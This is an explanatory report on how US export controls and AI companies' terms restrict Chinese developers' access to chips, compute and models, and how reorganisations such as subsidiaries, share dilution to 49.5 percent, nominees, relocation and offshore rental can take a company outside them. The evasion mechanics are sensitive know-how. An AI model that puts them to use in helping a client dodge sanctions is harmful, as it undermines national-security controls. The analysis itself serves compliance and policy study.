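# Anti-evasion rules for AI access restrictions when a developer moves operation to another company

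## What AI access restrictions cover, and how a reorganisation can take a company outside them

An access restriction is a rule, order or contract term that limits who may obtain advanced chips, computing power or an AI model. Governments impose such restrictions mostly for national security, and some AI companies impose their own. Nearly all identify the restricted party by an outward fact, such as its name or the country of its headquarters, and a company can change many of these facts. It can form a subsidiary, sell a business, register in another country, or rent technology it may not buy. Anti-evasion rules are the tests a regulator, court or supplier uses to decide whether the restriction still applies after the change. The main examples come from US law and concern Chinese companies' access to American technology.

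### Chips, compute and models

The restrictions began with chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models. The United States has limited exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022 through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, or a release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. A reexport is the shipment of an item from one foreign country to another, as when a Singapore distributor sends American servers to Malaysia. A transfer (in-country) is a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country. The item doesn't have to move, so a Malaysian data centre makes a transfer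 if it hands a rack of servers to a new user in the same building.

Items of US origin stay subject to the EAR wherever they are, and so do certain foreign products made with US technology. But a seller needs a licence, meaning BIS's approval of the transaction, only if another provision requires one because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what the recipient will do with it. A licence requirement is not always a ban. For example, BIS has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case since January 2026, according to its *News and Updates* (2026).

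The Entity List is one of those further provisions. It is BIS's list of persons, and sometimes addresses, that the government reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Supplying a listed party with the items specified in its entry requires a licence. Some entries cover every item subject to the EAR and others cover only some of them, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025).

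A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to use one over a network, in a data centre elsewhere, without taking possession of it. This remote access gives the customer compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) compares that advice with the rule of November 2026, which requires suppliers to get a licence for chips bound for foreign data centres that sell large amounts of compute to Chinese and certain other companies.

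The United States has no general rule in force for models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the export of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, but the government never enforced it. The November 2026 rule formally removed that control, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The government can still give orders to one company at a time. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, an is-informed letter, which tells a named company that it needs a licence for specified transactions. The licence requirement covered any release of the company's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Commerce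 Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), which adds that the Commerce Department had never before treated access to a model as an export. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

AI companies restrict access by contract. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic said that firms from regions where it does not sell, including China, were still using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It therefore extended its restrictions to organisations controlled through ownership from such regions, wherever they operate. A supplier can enforce such a term by refusing service.

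Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* reports that China also banned the export of AI technologies, including frontier models and source code, during 2026. A Chinese developer that moves a model abroad may therefore have to satisfy two governments.

### What a restriction attaches to

Whether one of these restrictions applies depends on a name, a place, an owner, a use or an item, and often on more than one of them.

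The Entity List restricts exports to named parties, so an exporter checks whether its customer is on the list. Other restrictions depend on where the goods are going, or on where the customer or its parent is headquartered. Under the November 2026 rule, advanced chips need a licence for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exclusion for recipients that have US headquarters or a US parent. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the chip licence requirement dating from November 2023 covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) attributes the guidance to industry confusion over which rules BIS was still enforcing.

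Some restrictions depend on ownership. Anthropic's terms exclude entities more than 50 percent owned by companies from unsupported regions, and BIS's Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended until 10 January 2027, also applies by ownership. Others depend on use, which is harder to see from outside. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November rule means that chips already installed in a foreign data centre can come under a new licence requirement when the operator starts selling their capacity to different customers. Restrictions can also depend on the item itself. The chip rules cover processors above set levels of performance, and Lutnick's letter covered two named models.

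A single rule often requires several of these facts together. The 2023 chip requirement applies only if the item is an advanced chip and the customer belongs to a company with its headquarters in one of the specified countries. But the rules overlap, so a company that avoids one may still be covered by another. If a Chinese company on the Entity List forms a subsidiary in Singapore, the subsidiary may fall outside the list, but the headquarters requirement still covers its chip purchases. To avoid the restrictions entirely, a company has to change at least one of the facts that each applicable rule depends on.

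### The common reorganisations

Here, a reorganisation means any change in the company that owns, runs or pays for a model or the chips behind it. Five kinds come up repeatedly.

| Reorganisation | What happens | Attachment it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| New subsidiary | The restricted company forms a new company and gives it the staff, contracts or model | Name |
| Sale to a friendly buyer | The restricted company sells the business to someone it trusts, such as a former executive | Owner, and usually name |
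| Moved headquarters | The company, or a new parent above it, sets up its seat in another country | Place |
| Renting in place of buying | An operator abroad buys the chips and sells time on them | Item, since the restricted company never acquires a chip, and place, since the chip stays in a permitted country |
| Licensing the model to a partner | An independent company runs the model under its own name and obtains the chips itself | Name and owner, and place if the partner is abroad |

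For years, a firm on the Entity List could restore much of its supply by incorporating a new company, so long as the listed firm was not itself the purchaser or end user. In an older answer to exporters, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described subsidiaries, parents and sister companies as legally distinct from the listed entity. When BIS announced the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, it conceded that the list had until then left out every company it did not name, "even if there were extensive corporate and financial ties with listed entities".

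A company cannot get around a headquarters requirement by setting up a subsidiary; it has to move its parent company. Manus, an AI start-up from Wuhan, moved its business registration to Singapore in 2025. According to the Hindustan Times, it did so to avoid US limits on investment in Chinese AI, and Meta later bought it for $2 billion, but the Chinese authorities then ordered the two companies to undo the sale.

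Renting has probably mattered most in practice. *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* (Jacobs) relays Financial Times reporting that both Chinese companies were training their newest language models in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere in the region, on capacity leased from non-Chinese operators. The sources dated the shift to April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Trade data are consistent with this account. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the leading importers of advanced American AI chips. Some of those chips may have gone on to China illegally, as US authorities suspect in the case of the Singapore company Megaspeed, so the import figures alone cannot show how much of the demand came from lawful rental.

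Most reorganisations have ordinary business reasons. Companies form subsidiaries to hold local contracts and limit liability, and small developers rent compute because they cannot afford a data centre. Foreign capital is also a strong draw. The Hindustan Times article describes a Singapore-registered firm with Chinese and Singaporean managers that has most of its engineering done by contractors in Chengdu. Its bosses reckon that American investors would value it at ten to fifteen times its value in China, where AI companies face a price war and customers unwilling to pay for subscriptions. Motives can also be mixed, as they were at Manus, whose founders wanted to avoid a rule on investment rather than one on chips. It is therefore hard to tell from the outward form of a reorganisation whether anyone meant to evade a particular restriction.

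### Control and purpose

When a reorganisation takes a company outside a restriction, regulators, courts and suppliers still have to decide whether the restriction applies to the business under the new company. They decide this by looking at control or purpose.

On a control-based reading, the decision-maker looks at who appoints the new company's managers, who can veto its plans, and whose instructions its engineers follow. If the restricted company still gives the orders, the decision-maker treats the new company as restricted too. Anthropic reasoned this way in 2025. It was concerned that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the people running the company can do little to resist, wherever they work. On that view, power over the subsidiary is itself the danger, whatever the subsidiary currently does.

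On a purpose-based reading, the decision-maker considers what the restriction was meant to prevent and who benefits from the new arrangement. BIS reasoned this way when it presented the November 2026 rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Some laws and contracts make this approach explicit in an anti-evasion clause, which forbids acts done to get round a restriction even if each step is lawful by itself.

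The two readings give different results for rentals like Alibaba's. In Jacobs's account, the foreign operators run the data centres and keep legal control of the hardware. If Alibaba does not direct those operators, a control-based reading does not cover the arrangement. But if the chip controls exist to keep Chinese developers from training leading models on American hardware, the lease defeats them about as well as a purchase would. Conversely, a Chinese retailer's wholly owned Singapore subsidiary might want a few advanced chips to sort photographs of its stock. A control-based reading would cover that sale, although very little that the US government fears would follow from it.

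A rule based on control has a practical advantage because control usually leaves traces in share registers, board minutes and contracts, though people who trust each other can manage without written records. It misses cooperation between companies that are truly independent. A rule based on purpose can reach arrangements that no drafter foresaw, but only if people can agree on the purpose, and Lutnick's letter shows how hard that can be. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he did not explain why the restriction was necessary. He did cite a provision on military-intelligence users which, as Mondaq observes, concerns specific countries such as China and Russia, while the order covered every foreign person in the world. Anyone who inferred the purpose from that provision would have let a programmer in Canada use the models, although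 the wording of the order barred her.

### The running example

The following case is invented, and its facts stay the same throughout.

Company A, an AI developer headquartered in China, is on the Entity List, and its entry covers all items subject to the EAR. A moves the operation of its model to Company B, a new company in Singapore that is not named on any list. A holds 40 percent of B's shares, A's former chief engineer holds 25 percent, and an investment fund with no connection to A holds the other 35 percent.

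A keeps ownership of the model and licenses the weights to B. Only A may update them. B rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips from a data centre in Malaysia, and A uses 600 of them.

US rules measure a chip's computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which regulators add up across chips. National Law Review puts one H100 at 15,832 TPP. The 1,000 chips that B rents total about 15.8 million TPP, and the 600 that A uses total about 9.5 million.

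## Ownership tests: the 50 percent rules of governments and AI companies

An ownership test is the most direct way to cover a restricted company's new subsidiaries. It extends a restriction to any company in which restricted parties hold a set share, usually half, so the regulator does not have to find and name each one. BIS adopted such a test for the Entity List in September 2025 and suspended it six weeks later. During the suspension, BIS has returned to an older standard that leaves out most subsidiaries.

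### The "legally distinct" standard and its gap

Under the older standard, a subsidiary is "legally distinct" from its listed parent, so the restriction does not cover it unless BIS lists it separately. The restriction does cover a branch, even one that trades under another name, because the branch belongs to the same legal person as the company. This standard applies again while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

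Under the old standard, most entries also covered a listed company only in the country under which BIS had listed it. A listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia could therefore buy the goods, unless BIS had listed the office too or the seller had information that the goods were meant for the company in China.

BIS dealt with the gap by listing affiliates individually. It added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to the Entity List in May 2019, and had added more than 150 Huawei affiliates by August 2020. BIS later acknowledged in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (Federal Register, 2025) that this work took substantial effort and that a listed company could always form another company.

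In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a new company in Shenzhen whose investors were Honor's dealers and a business owned by the city government. Huawei said it would keep no shares and take no part in management. The listing had cut Huawei's phones off from most American chips and from Google's apps. Under its new owners, Honor resumed buying chips from Qualcomm and installing Google's software. In August 2021 a group of Republican members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to list Honor, arguing that the sale was a way around the controls, but BIS never did.

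### How the Affiliates Rule works

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. It automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate. Exporters have to identify these companies themselves.

The rule counts stakes held by parties on the Entity List, the Military End-User List (companies BIS regards as serving certain foreign militaries), and part of the Treasury Department's list of sanctioned persons. It adds these stakes together across owners and lists. Kharon, a company that sells ownership screening, gives the example of a firm owned 25 percent by an Entity List company and 25 percent by a company on the military list. The rule covers that firm, and nothing in its text requires the two owners to have acted together or even to know of each other.

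Once the rule covers a company, the company takes on the terms of its most restricted owner. In BIS's example, one listed owner holds 35 percent of a company and needs a licence for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption that BIS will refuse. Another holds 15 percent, needs a licence only for items on BIS's control list, and gets case-by-case review. The company is subject to the harsher terms, and would be even if the two owners swapped stakes. Likewise, if only one of two listed owners qualifies for a licence exception, which lets some exports go ahead without a licence, the jointly owned company cannot use it.

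The Affiliates Rule covers only foreign companies. It does not cover a listed company's wholly owned subsidiary in California, though other export rules may still apply to what the subsidiary does. The restriction also passes only from owner to subsidiary. Kharon points out that an unlisted parent does not become restricted because BIS has listed its subsidiary. Sister companies therefore seem to fall outside the rule too. If the shareholders of a listed company set up a new firm in their own names, the listed company owns none of it, and the rule does not apply unless the shareholders are themselves on a list.

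Exporters often cannot tell how much of a customer a listed party owns, so BIS added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, to its compliance guidance. An exporter that knows a foreign customer has a listed owner must find out the percentage. If it can't, it must get a licence or find an applicable exception before it ships. The licence application must describe the exporter's inquiries and explain why they failed. If BIS establishes that the listed share is under 50 percent, it returns the application with a note that the sale needs no licence.

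Strict liability backs up the red flag. An exporter that ships to a covered company without a licence breaks the rule even if it did not know, or did not ask, who the owners were, although BIS considers knowledge when it sets the penalty.

A company covered automatically by the 50 percent rule can ask the End-User Review Committee, a panel of officials from several departments, to exclude it on the ground that it poses no significant risk of passing goods to its listed owner. The committee can also list a company in which the listed share is below 50 percent, if specific facts point to a risk. BIS expected about 245 additional licence applications and 35 exclusion requests a year. These figures leave out the much larger number of ownership checks that exporters would have to make to find out that they needed no licence.

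### The Treasury rule behind it

BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US financial sanctions, and modelled its guidelines on guidance that OFAC issued in August 2014. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is generally blocked if blocked persons own half or more of it, again directly or indirectly and in aggregate. BIS chose the same number because banks and exporters already screened for 50 percent ownership under the sanctions rules and would have needed a second system for a different threshold.

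Ownership has different consequences under the two rules. When OFAC treats a company as blocked, Americans may not deal with it without authorisation and must freeze any of its property they hold. BIS's Affiliates Rule only creates a licence requirement, and only for items subject to the EAR, but it follows those items abroad and binds foreign resellers who have no other connection with the United States. The Affiliates Rule also covers only some of the people OFAC has sanctioned, including those under the Russia, terrorism and weapons proliferation programmes. OFAC's rule has stayed in force throughout BIS's suspension of the Affiliates Rule, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* stresses, so an exporter that has stopped checking ownership may still break sanctions law.

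### Adding up the shares

The 50 percent rules apply one level at a time through a chain of companies, so the calculation "resets" at each level, as Kharon puts it. Suppose a listed company owns half of a Hong Kong holding company, which owns half of a Singapore firm. The Hong Kong company is restricted because a listed company owns half of it, and the Singapore firm is restricted because the Hong Kong company owns half of it. Much of the confusion about the rules concerns such chains, because it is natural to multiply the stakes, which would give the listed company only a 25 percent interest in the Singapore firm.

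A listed company that owns 49 percent of a holding company has a 49 percent interest in everything the holding company wholly owns, but that stake doesn't make any of it restricted. The table shows how the main cases would be treated with the Affiliates Rule in force. X and Y are unlisted foreign companies.

| Who owns what | Calculation | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| One listed company owns 30% of X, another owns 20% | 30 + 20 = 50 | Yes |
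| A listed company owns 50% of X; X owns 50% of Y | X reaches 50, so X's whole 50% stake in Y counts | Yes, both X and Y |
| A listed company owns 50% of X and 10% of Y; X owns 40% of Y | 10 + 40 = 50 | Yes, both X and Y |
| A listed company owns 49% of X; X owns all of Y | X stays below 50, so its stake in Y does not count | No, neither |
| A listed company owns 49% of X and appoints most of its board | 49 | No |

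The last row follows because the Affiliates Rule counts only ownership. Board seats, vetoes and management contracts do not count toward the 50 percent threshold, and only a control test would cover them. However, BIS considers a significant minority stake or an overlapping board a sign that goods may end up with the listed owner. It told exporters to inquire further in such cases and to bear in mind that it may list the company later.

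### Company B under the ownership test

In the running example, A is B's only listed shareholder and holds 40 percent, so the Affiliates Rule would not cover B even if the rule were in force. A seller who looked up B's shareholders would find a listed company with a large minority stake and a second shareholder who used to work for that company. BIS advises caution in such cases, but the stake alone does not create a licence requirement.

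The answer changes if the former chief engineer, who holds 25 percent, is A's nominee, meaning that he holds the shares in his own name but for A. The listed share is then 40 plus 25, or 65 percent. Even 10 of his 25 points would be enough, since they would bring A to exactly 50. Nominees do not appear in the text of the rule, so this depends on reading indirect ownership to include shares that someone else holds on A's behalf. That seems the natural reading, and BIS did say that it was concerned about listed companies hiding their stakes. Proving the arrangement is a separate question, but strict liability puts the risk on the seller. If the seller relies on the share register and ships to B, and the nominee agreement comes to light a year later, the seller has made an unlicensed export.

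Because A's entry covers all items subject to the EAR, suppliers would need a licence to send B nearly anything American, even an office laptop, if the rule covered B. The rule alone would not settle how the 1,000 rented chips are treated, because they fall under the separate rules on remote access.

This is all hypothetical for now. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, B is a legally distinct company and the Entity List does not reach it through its shareholders, whether A owns 40 percent, 65 percent or all of it. Proof that the engineer was a nominee might still matter in another way. In published answers to exporters, quoted by Kharon, BIS warns that a company acting as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for a listed party probably breaks the export rules if it arranges deals that the listed party could not make itself. That warning depends on what B does for A and applies with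 or without the Affiliates Rule.

### When the rule comes back

The Affiliates Rule was in force for 42 days, from 29 September to 9 November 2025. In trade talks, the United States agreed to suspend the rule, and China agreed in return to suspend its October 2025 controls on rare earth minerals. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments had extended their truce to 10 January 2027, and BIS extended the suspension to the same date. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason of its own for the extension.

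It is unclear exactly which day the Affiliates Rule will return. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the summary has the suspension running "through" 10 January 2027, while the paragraph on dates has the rule stayed "until" that day. BIS named no date for the rule's return. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect on 10 January, and Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) gives the same effective date. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) has the requirements returning after the suspension expires, without naming a day.

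The best available evidence on this point is the earlier notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). It stayed the rule "until November 9, 2026" and reinstated it from 10 November, which suggests that when BIS stays a rule until a certain day, the suspension includes that day. The word "through" supports the same reading. On that reading, the last day of the suspension is Sunday 10 January, and the rule returns on Monday 11 January 2027 unless BIS acts first. An exporter with a shipment due that weekend would lose little by waiting for BIS to confirm the date.

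The safer reading is that only the older duties remain during the suspension. An exporter must still look into warning signs that a customer is buying for a listed company, but no provision now in force requires it to establish the ownership percentage. Crowell & Moring write that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues despite the suspension, but this is hard to reconcile with the notices, because BIS stayed its amendments to Part 732 of the regulations, and Red Flag 29 is one of those amendments.

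It is uncertain whether the rule will return. According to National Law Review, it is likely to remain a bargaining tool that Washington could suspend again, revise or bring back at short notice. BIS has not changed the text and has deferred considering public comments to a later rulemaking. For a company planning a reorganisation, this uncertainty matters nearly as much as the threshold. A listed developer could lawfully form a wholly owned subsidiary in December 2026, and that subsidiary could become restricted in January.

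### Anthropic's ownership ban

AI companies can add an ownership test to their terms of service whether or not there is a trade truce. Anthropic did so on 4 September 2025, a few weeks before BIS adopted its 50 percent rule. Anthropic's terms ban organisations controlled from unsupported regions, and they count direct or indirect majority ownership as one form of control.

Anthropic's test depends on where a company's owners are headquartered, while the BIS test depends on whether they are on a list. Anthropic therefore excludes the subsidiaries of thousands of Chinese companies that no government has accused of anything. Its threshold is more than 50 percent, while BIS's is 50 percent or more. A joint venture split equally between a Chinese company and a Singaporean one would not meet Anthropic's threshold, but the Affiliates Rule would cover it if the Chinese partner were on the Entity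 List. Because Anthropic's wording covers more than majority ownership, Anthropic can also refuse a company with a smaller Chinese stake if it concludes that the stake gives control. If Company B applied to use Claude, A's 40 percent stake would be below the threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse B. If the engineer were A's nominee, B would exceed the threshold.

Besides its concern about Chinese law, Anthropic had a commercial concern that such companies would use its models to advance their own through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, an Anthropic executive acknowledged that the company would probably lose some business to competitors because of the ban. The ban also covers customers who reach the models through cloud services.

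Enforcement has been uneven. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports a Financial Times finding that companies including Ant Financial, a Chinese payments group, had used Claude through overseas subsidiaries, cloud providers and other workarounds. The 2025 change was supposed to exclude overseas subsidiaries, so Anthropic seems to have had less trouble with its definition than with finding out who its customers were. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that an updated policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, bases access on both the user's location and the company's ownership.

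### Why OpenAI and Google sell to Chinese-owned units

OpenAI and Google have set different limits. In July 2026 both confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin 2026). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies that the United States accuses of links to the Chinese military. Alibaba is challenging its listing in court.

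The sales were lawful, and the Affiliates Rule would not have changed that. Its 50 percent test counts only owners on three lists, and the Pentagon's list is not one of them. The United States also had no general control on access to models, so there was no licence requirement that could extend to a subsidiary.

OpenAI explained that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access", according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. It blocks direct access from China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its tools in countries where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. 최's *오픈AI·구글, 美 국방부 블랙리스트 中 기업에 AI 모델 판매* adds a political reason: OpenAI wants AI shaped by democratic values to spread further in the world than the AI of authoritarian governments. In June, OpenAI cut off API users linked to Alibaba after detecting signs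 of distillation and reported them to the US government, according to Free Press Journal.

Google said that its services are available in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that forbid distillation. It conceded that geographic limits are not enough to stop sophisticated users. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, disagrees with both companies. He argues that no company headquartered in China should get the most advanced models anywhere in the world.

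The disagreement is over whether a supplier can detect misuse as it happens. OpenAI's approach depends on monitoring, and the Alibaba suspension shows that its monitoring detected something, though not how much it had missed before then. Anthropic's approach removes the need to monitor Chinese-owned customers, but only those that disclose their ownership. Anthropic told Congress that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28 million exchanges with Claude. A stricter ownership percentage would not have prevented this, because people who open accounts under false names do not report ownership truthfully.

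### Certainty and the 49 percent company

A 50 percent rule is attractive because two people with the same share register will reach the same answer. An exporter in Rotterdam can add up the stakes of a Singapore company's listed shareholders without judging whether the company is sincere. Software can do most of this, and screening companies already sell it for sanctions compliance. The rule's certainty also gives affected companies fair warning, and BIS does not have to write a new rule each time a listed company forms another subsidiary.

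Checking ownership is cheap only where the registers are good. Where they are poor, or where the listed company is privately held, an exporter may have to pay for an investigation and then apply for a licence anyway. BIS accepted that its searchable list of restricted parties would no longer be complete once the Affiliates Rule applied, since it could not include companies restricted only through their owners.

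The more serious weakness is that certainty helps evaders as much as exporters. A listed company that owns half of a subsidiary can take it outside the rule without selling any shares. If the subsidiary has 100 shares and the listed company holds 50, the subsidiary can issue one new share to a friendly outsider, which reduces the listed company's stake to 50 of 101 shares, or 49.5 percent. The listed company can keep its board seats, supply contracts and engineers at the subsidiary, while its share of the profits falls by half a percentage point.

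BIS was aware of this and invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower. A lower threshold would make the rule harder to evade. Singapore company law, for example, requires three quarters of the votes for major changes such as amending a company's constitution, so a shareholder with 49 percent can block them but one with 24 percent cannot. Under a 25 percent threshold, A would have to give up that power to take B outside the rule, or trust someone else to vote as it wished. In the example, A's 40 percent would bring B within such a rule without anyone having to prove anything about the engineer.

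But a lower threshold would also cover many companies in which a listed party is a passive investor with no say, and exporters would have to trace much smaller holdings through the same bad registers. It still wouldn't cover a company that a listed party had sold completely. At any threshold, the Affiliates Rule would have covered Honor while Huawei owned it but not after the sale closed, if Huawei really kept no shares.

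BIS can still list companies below the 50 percent line by name, and a supplier that reads the guidance may decide that selling to a company 49 percent owned by listed parties isn't worth the trouble. But the company is free to buy until the listing takes effect, and a few months can be long enough to equip a data centre.

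## Headquarters and origin tests: when a company moves to another country

The 50 percent rules depend on a list, so they do not cover a Chinese AI developer that is neither listed nor owned by a listed party. The US chip rules cover such developers through a headquarters test. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 destination. Country Group D:5 consists of China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries, by National Law Review's count. For export control purposes China includes Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

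A company can leave this category by actually moving to another country. China has responded to such moves with its own claim, based on where the technology was developed. The start-up Manus left the American category in 2025 and faced the Chinese claim in 2026.

### Why BIS added headquarters in 2023

The first chip controls, of October 2022, applied to advanced chips going to China or Macau. A Chinese cloud company could still order the same chips for a data centre in Frankfurt. Since 17 November 2023, BIS has also required a licence for advanced chips going to countries outside the destination controls, if the seller knows that the chips are destined for a company from a restricted country. BIS (2023) explained that without this rule, Chinese companies could set up cloud or data servers in other countries and continue training their AI models there.

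If a German hospital group and the German subsidiary of a Shenzhen cloud provider each order 500 chips for the same building in Frankfurt, only the sale to the subsidiary needs a licence.

The 2023 rule also added Saudi Arabia and other countries to the list of destinations for which every sale of advanced chips needs a licence, because BIS feared that chips sold there would go on to China. In those countries, BIS's policy was to approve most sales to companies headquartered locally and refuse most sales to the local arms of Chinese companies.

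The headquarters control, as BIS wrote it in 2023, applies only if the seller has "knowledge", whereas the Affiliates Rule imposes strict liability. Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, which narrows the difference, so a seller who suspects that a customer belongs to a Chinese group gains little by not asking.

For about a year, exporters were unsure whether the headquarters requirement still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licence requirement, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that BIS had never stopped enforcing the headquarters requirement, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. The guidance added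 that, "until further notice", bona fide data centre operators need not stop using chips they already had.

BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) confirm that even a "worldwide" control does not cover shipments into the United States, since these are not exports. A Chinese company's subsidiary in California can therefore receive advanced chips there without a licence under this control.

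### What BIS has left undefined

The December 2023 answers and the May 2026 guidance repeatedly use "headquartered" and "ultimate parent" without defining either term. BIS (2024) added "wherever located" to the corresponding wording in the licence exceptions. This makes clear that a Chinese company's foreign offices count as Chinese, but it doesn't explain how to determine whether a company is Chinese.

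One of the 2023 answers shows that a company's location and its headquarters can differ. It concerns a company "located in China but headquartered in the U.S." or in an allied country, which needs parts for its chip-making equipment. Under a temporary licence, BIS allowed a Chinese manufacturer to supply them at that company's written direction. Since operating in China does not make the company's owner Chinese, by the same reasoning a Chinese owner does not become Singaporean by opening an office in Singapore.

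"Headquartered" could refer to where a company is incorporated, where its senior managers make decisions, or where most of its staff work. Incorporation is the easiest to check but the least plausible reading. The parent companies of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are all incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so a control based on incorporation would miss the companies it most obviously concerns.

The place of management is closest to the ordinary meaning of "headquarters", and an American judge would have a precedent for using it. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is its "nerve center", where its officers direct and coordinate its activities. The court warned judges to look past shams, such as a mail drop or a bare office with a computer. The case was about which courts may hear a lawsuit, and it does not bind BIS in reading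 its own chip rules.

"Ultimate parent" naturally means the company at the top of a chain of owners. It is unclear how strong a link makes one company another's parent. Owning most of the shares is surely enough, but an equal joint venture between a Chinese and a Singaporean company might have two parents or none.

The November 2026 rule on remote access may have widened the meaning of "ultimate parent". BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to check whether a foreign data centre's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from Macau or a D:5 country. According to the preamble, as quoted in National Law Review, the purpose is to keep companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight writes that the note imposing the check appears to treat control, as well as ownership, as relevant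 to identifying the ultimate parent.

That is a fair inference, but the note is about what an exporter must find out, and the licence requirement still uses the old formula. A seller may do the required checking, find that a customer has a Chinese minority shareholder with a veto over its budget, and still not know whether the sale needs a licence.

### Subsidiaries, Cayman companies and real moves

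The rule is easy to apply to a foreign subsidiary. If a Chinese company owns a Dutch company that owns a Malaysian one, the Malaysian company is covered because its ultimate parent is in China. Adding or renaming companies in the chain doesn't change this.

A Cayman holding company with staff in China is harder to classify. If its chief executive and board run it from Beijing, its headquarters are in Beijing on any sensible reading. If the chief executive and a few colleagues move to Singapore and take the real decisions there, while 300 engineers stay in Chengdu, a test based on where management sits would no longer treat the group as a restricted-country company, even though the engineers still do all the research. But the engineers' direct employer is probably a Chinese subsidiary headquartered in Chengdu, which is itself a restricted-country company. Supplying it with chips or large amounts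 of compute would still raise the question of whether a licence is needed.

The formula does not cover a company that has moved its managers, staff and parent company abroad. It uses the present tense ("is headquartered"), and the 2023 control depends on what the seller knows at the time of export, so a former headquarters in China does not count. The formula also has no waiting period.

Where a company moves still matters because of the November 2026 licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. The requirement would apply to a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore, but not to one that moved to Tokyo. If the start-up moved to California and ordered chips for a data centre in Malaysia, it would seem to qualify for the exclusion for US-headquartered recipients, provided the seller filed the required reports.

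### Manus: from China to Singapore and back

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022. In the spring of 2025, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it. The company then closed its China offices, laid off employees and re-incorporated its parent in Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). According to Reuters reporting cited in The Indian Express' *Why China blocked Meta's $2-bn deal for Manus AI*, the move took the company outside both the limits on investment in Chinese AI firms and China's own limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad.

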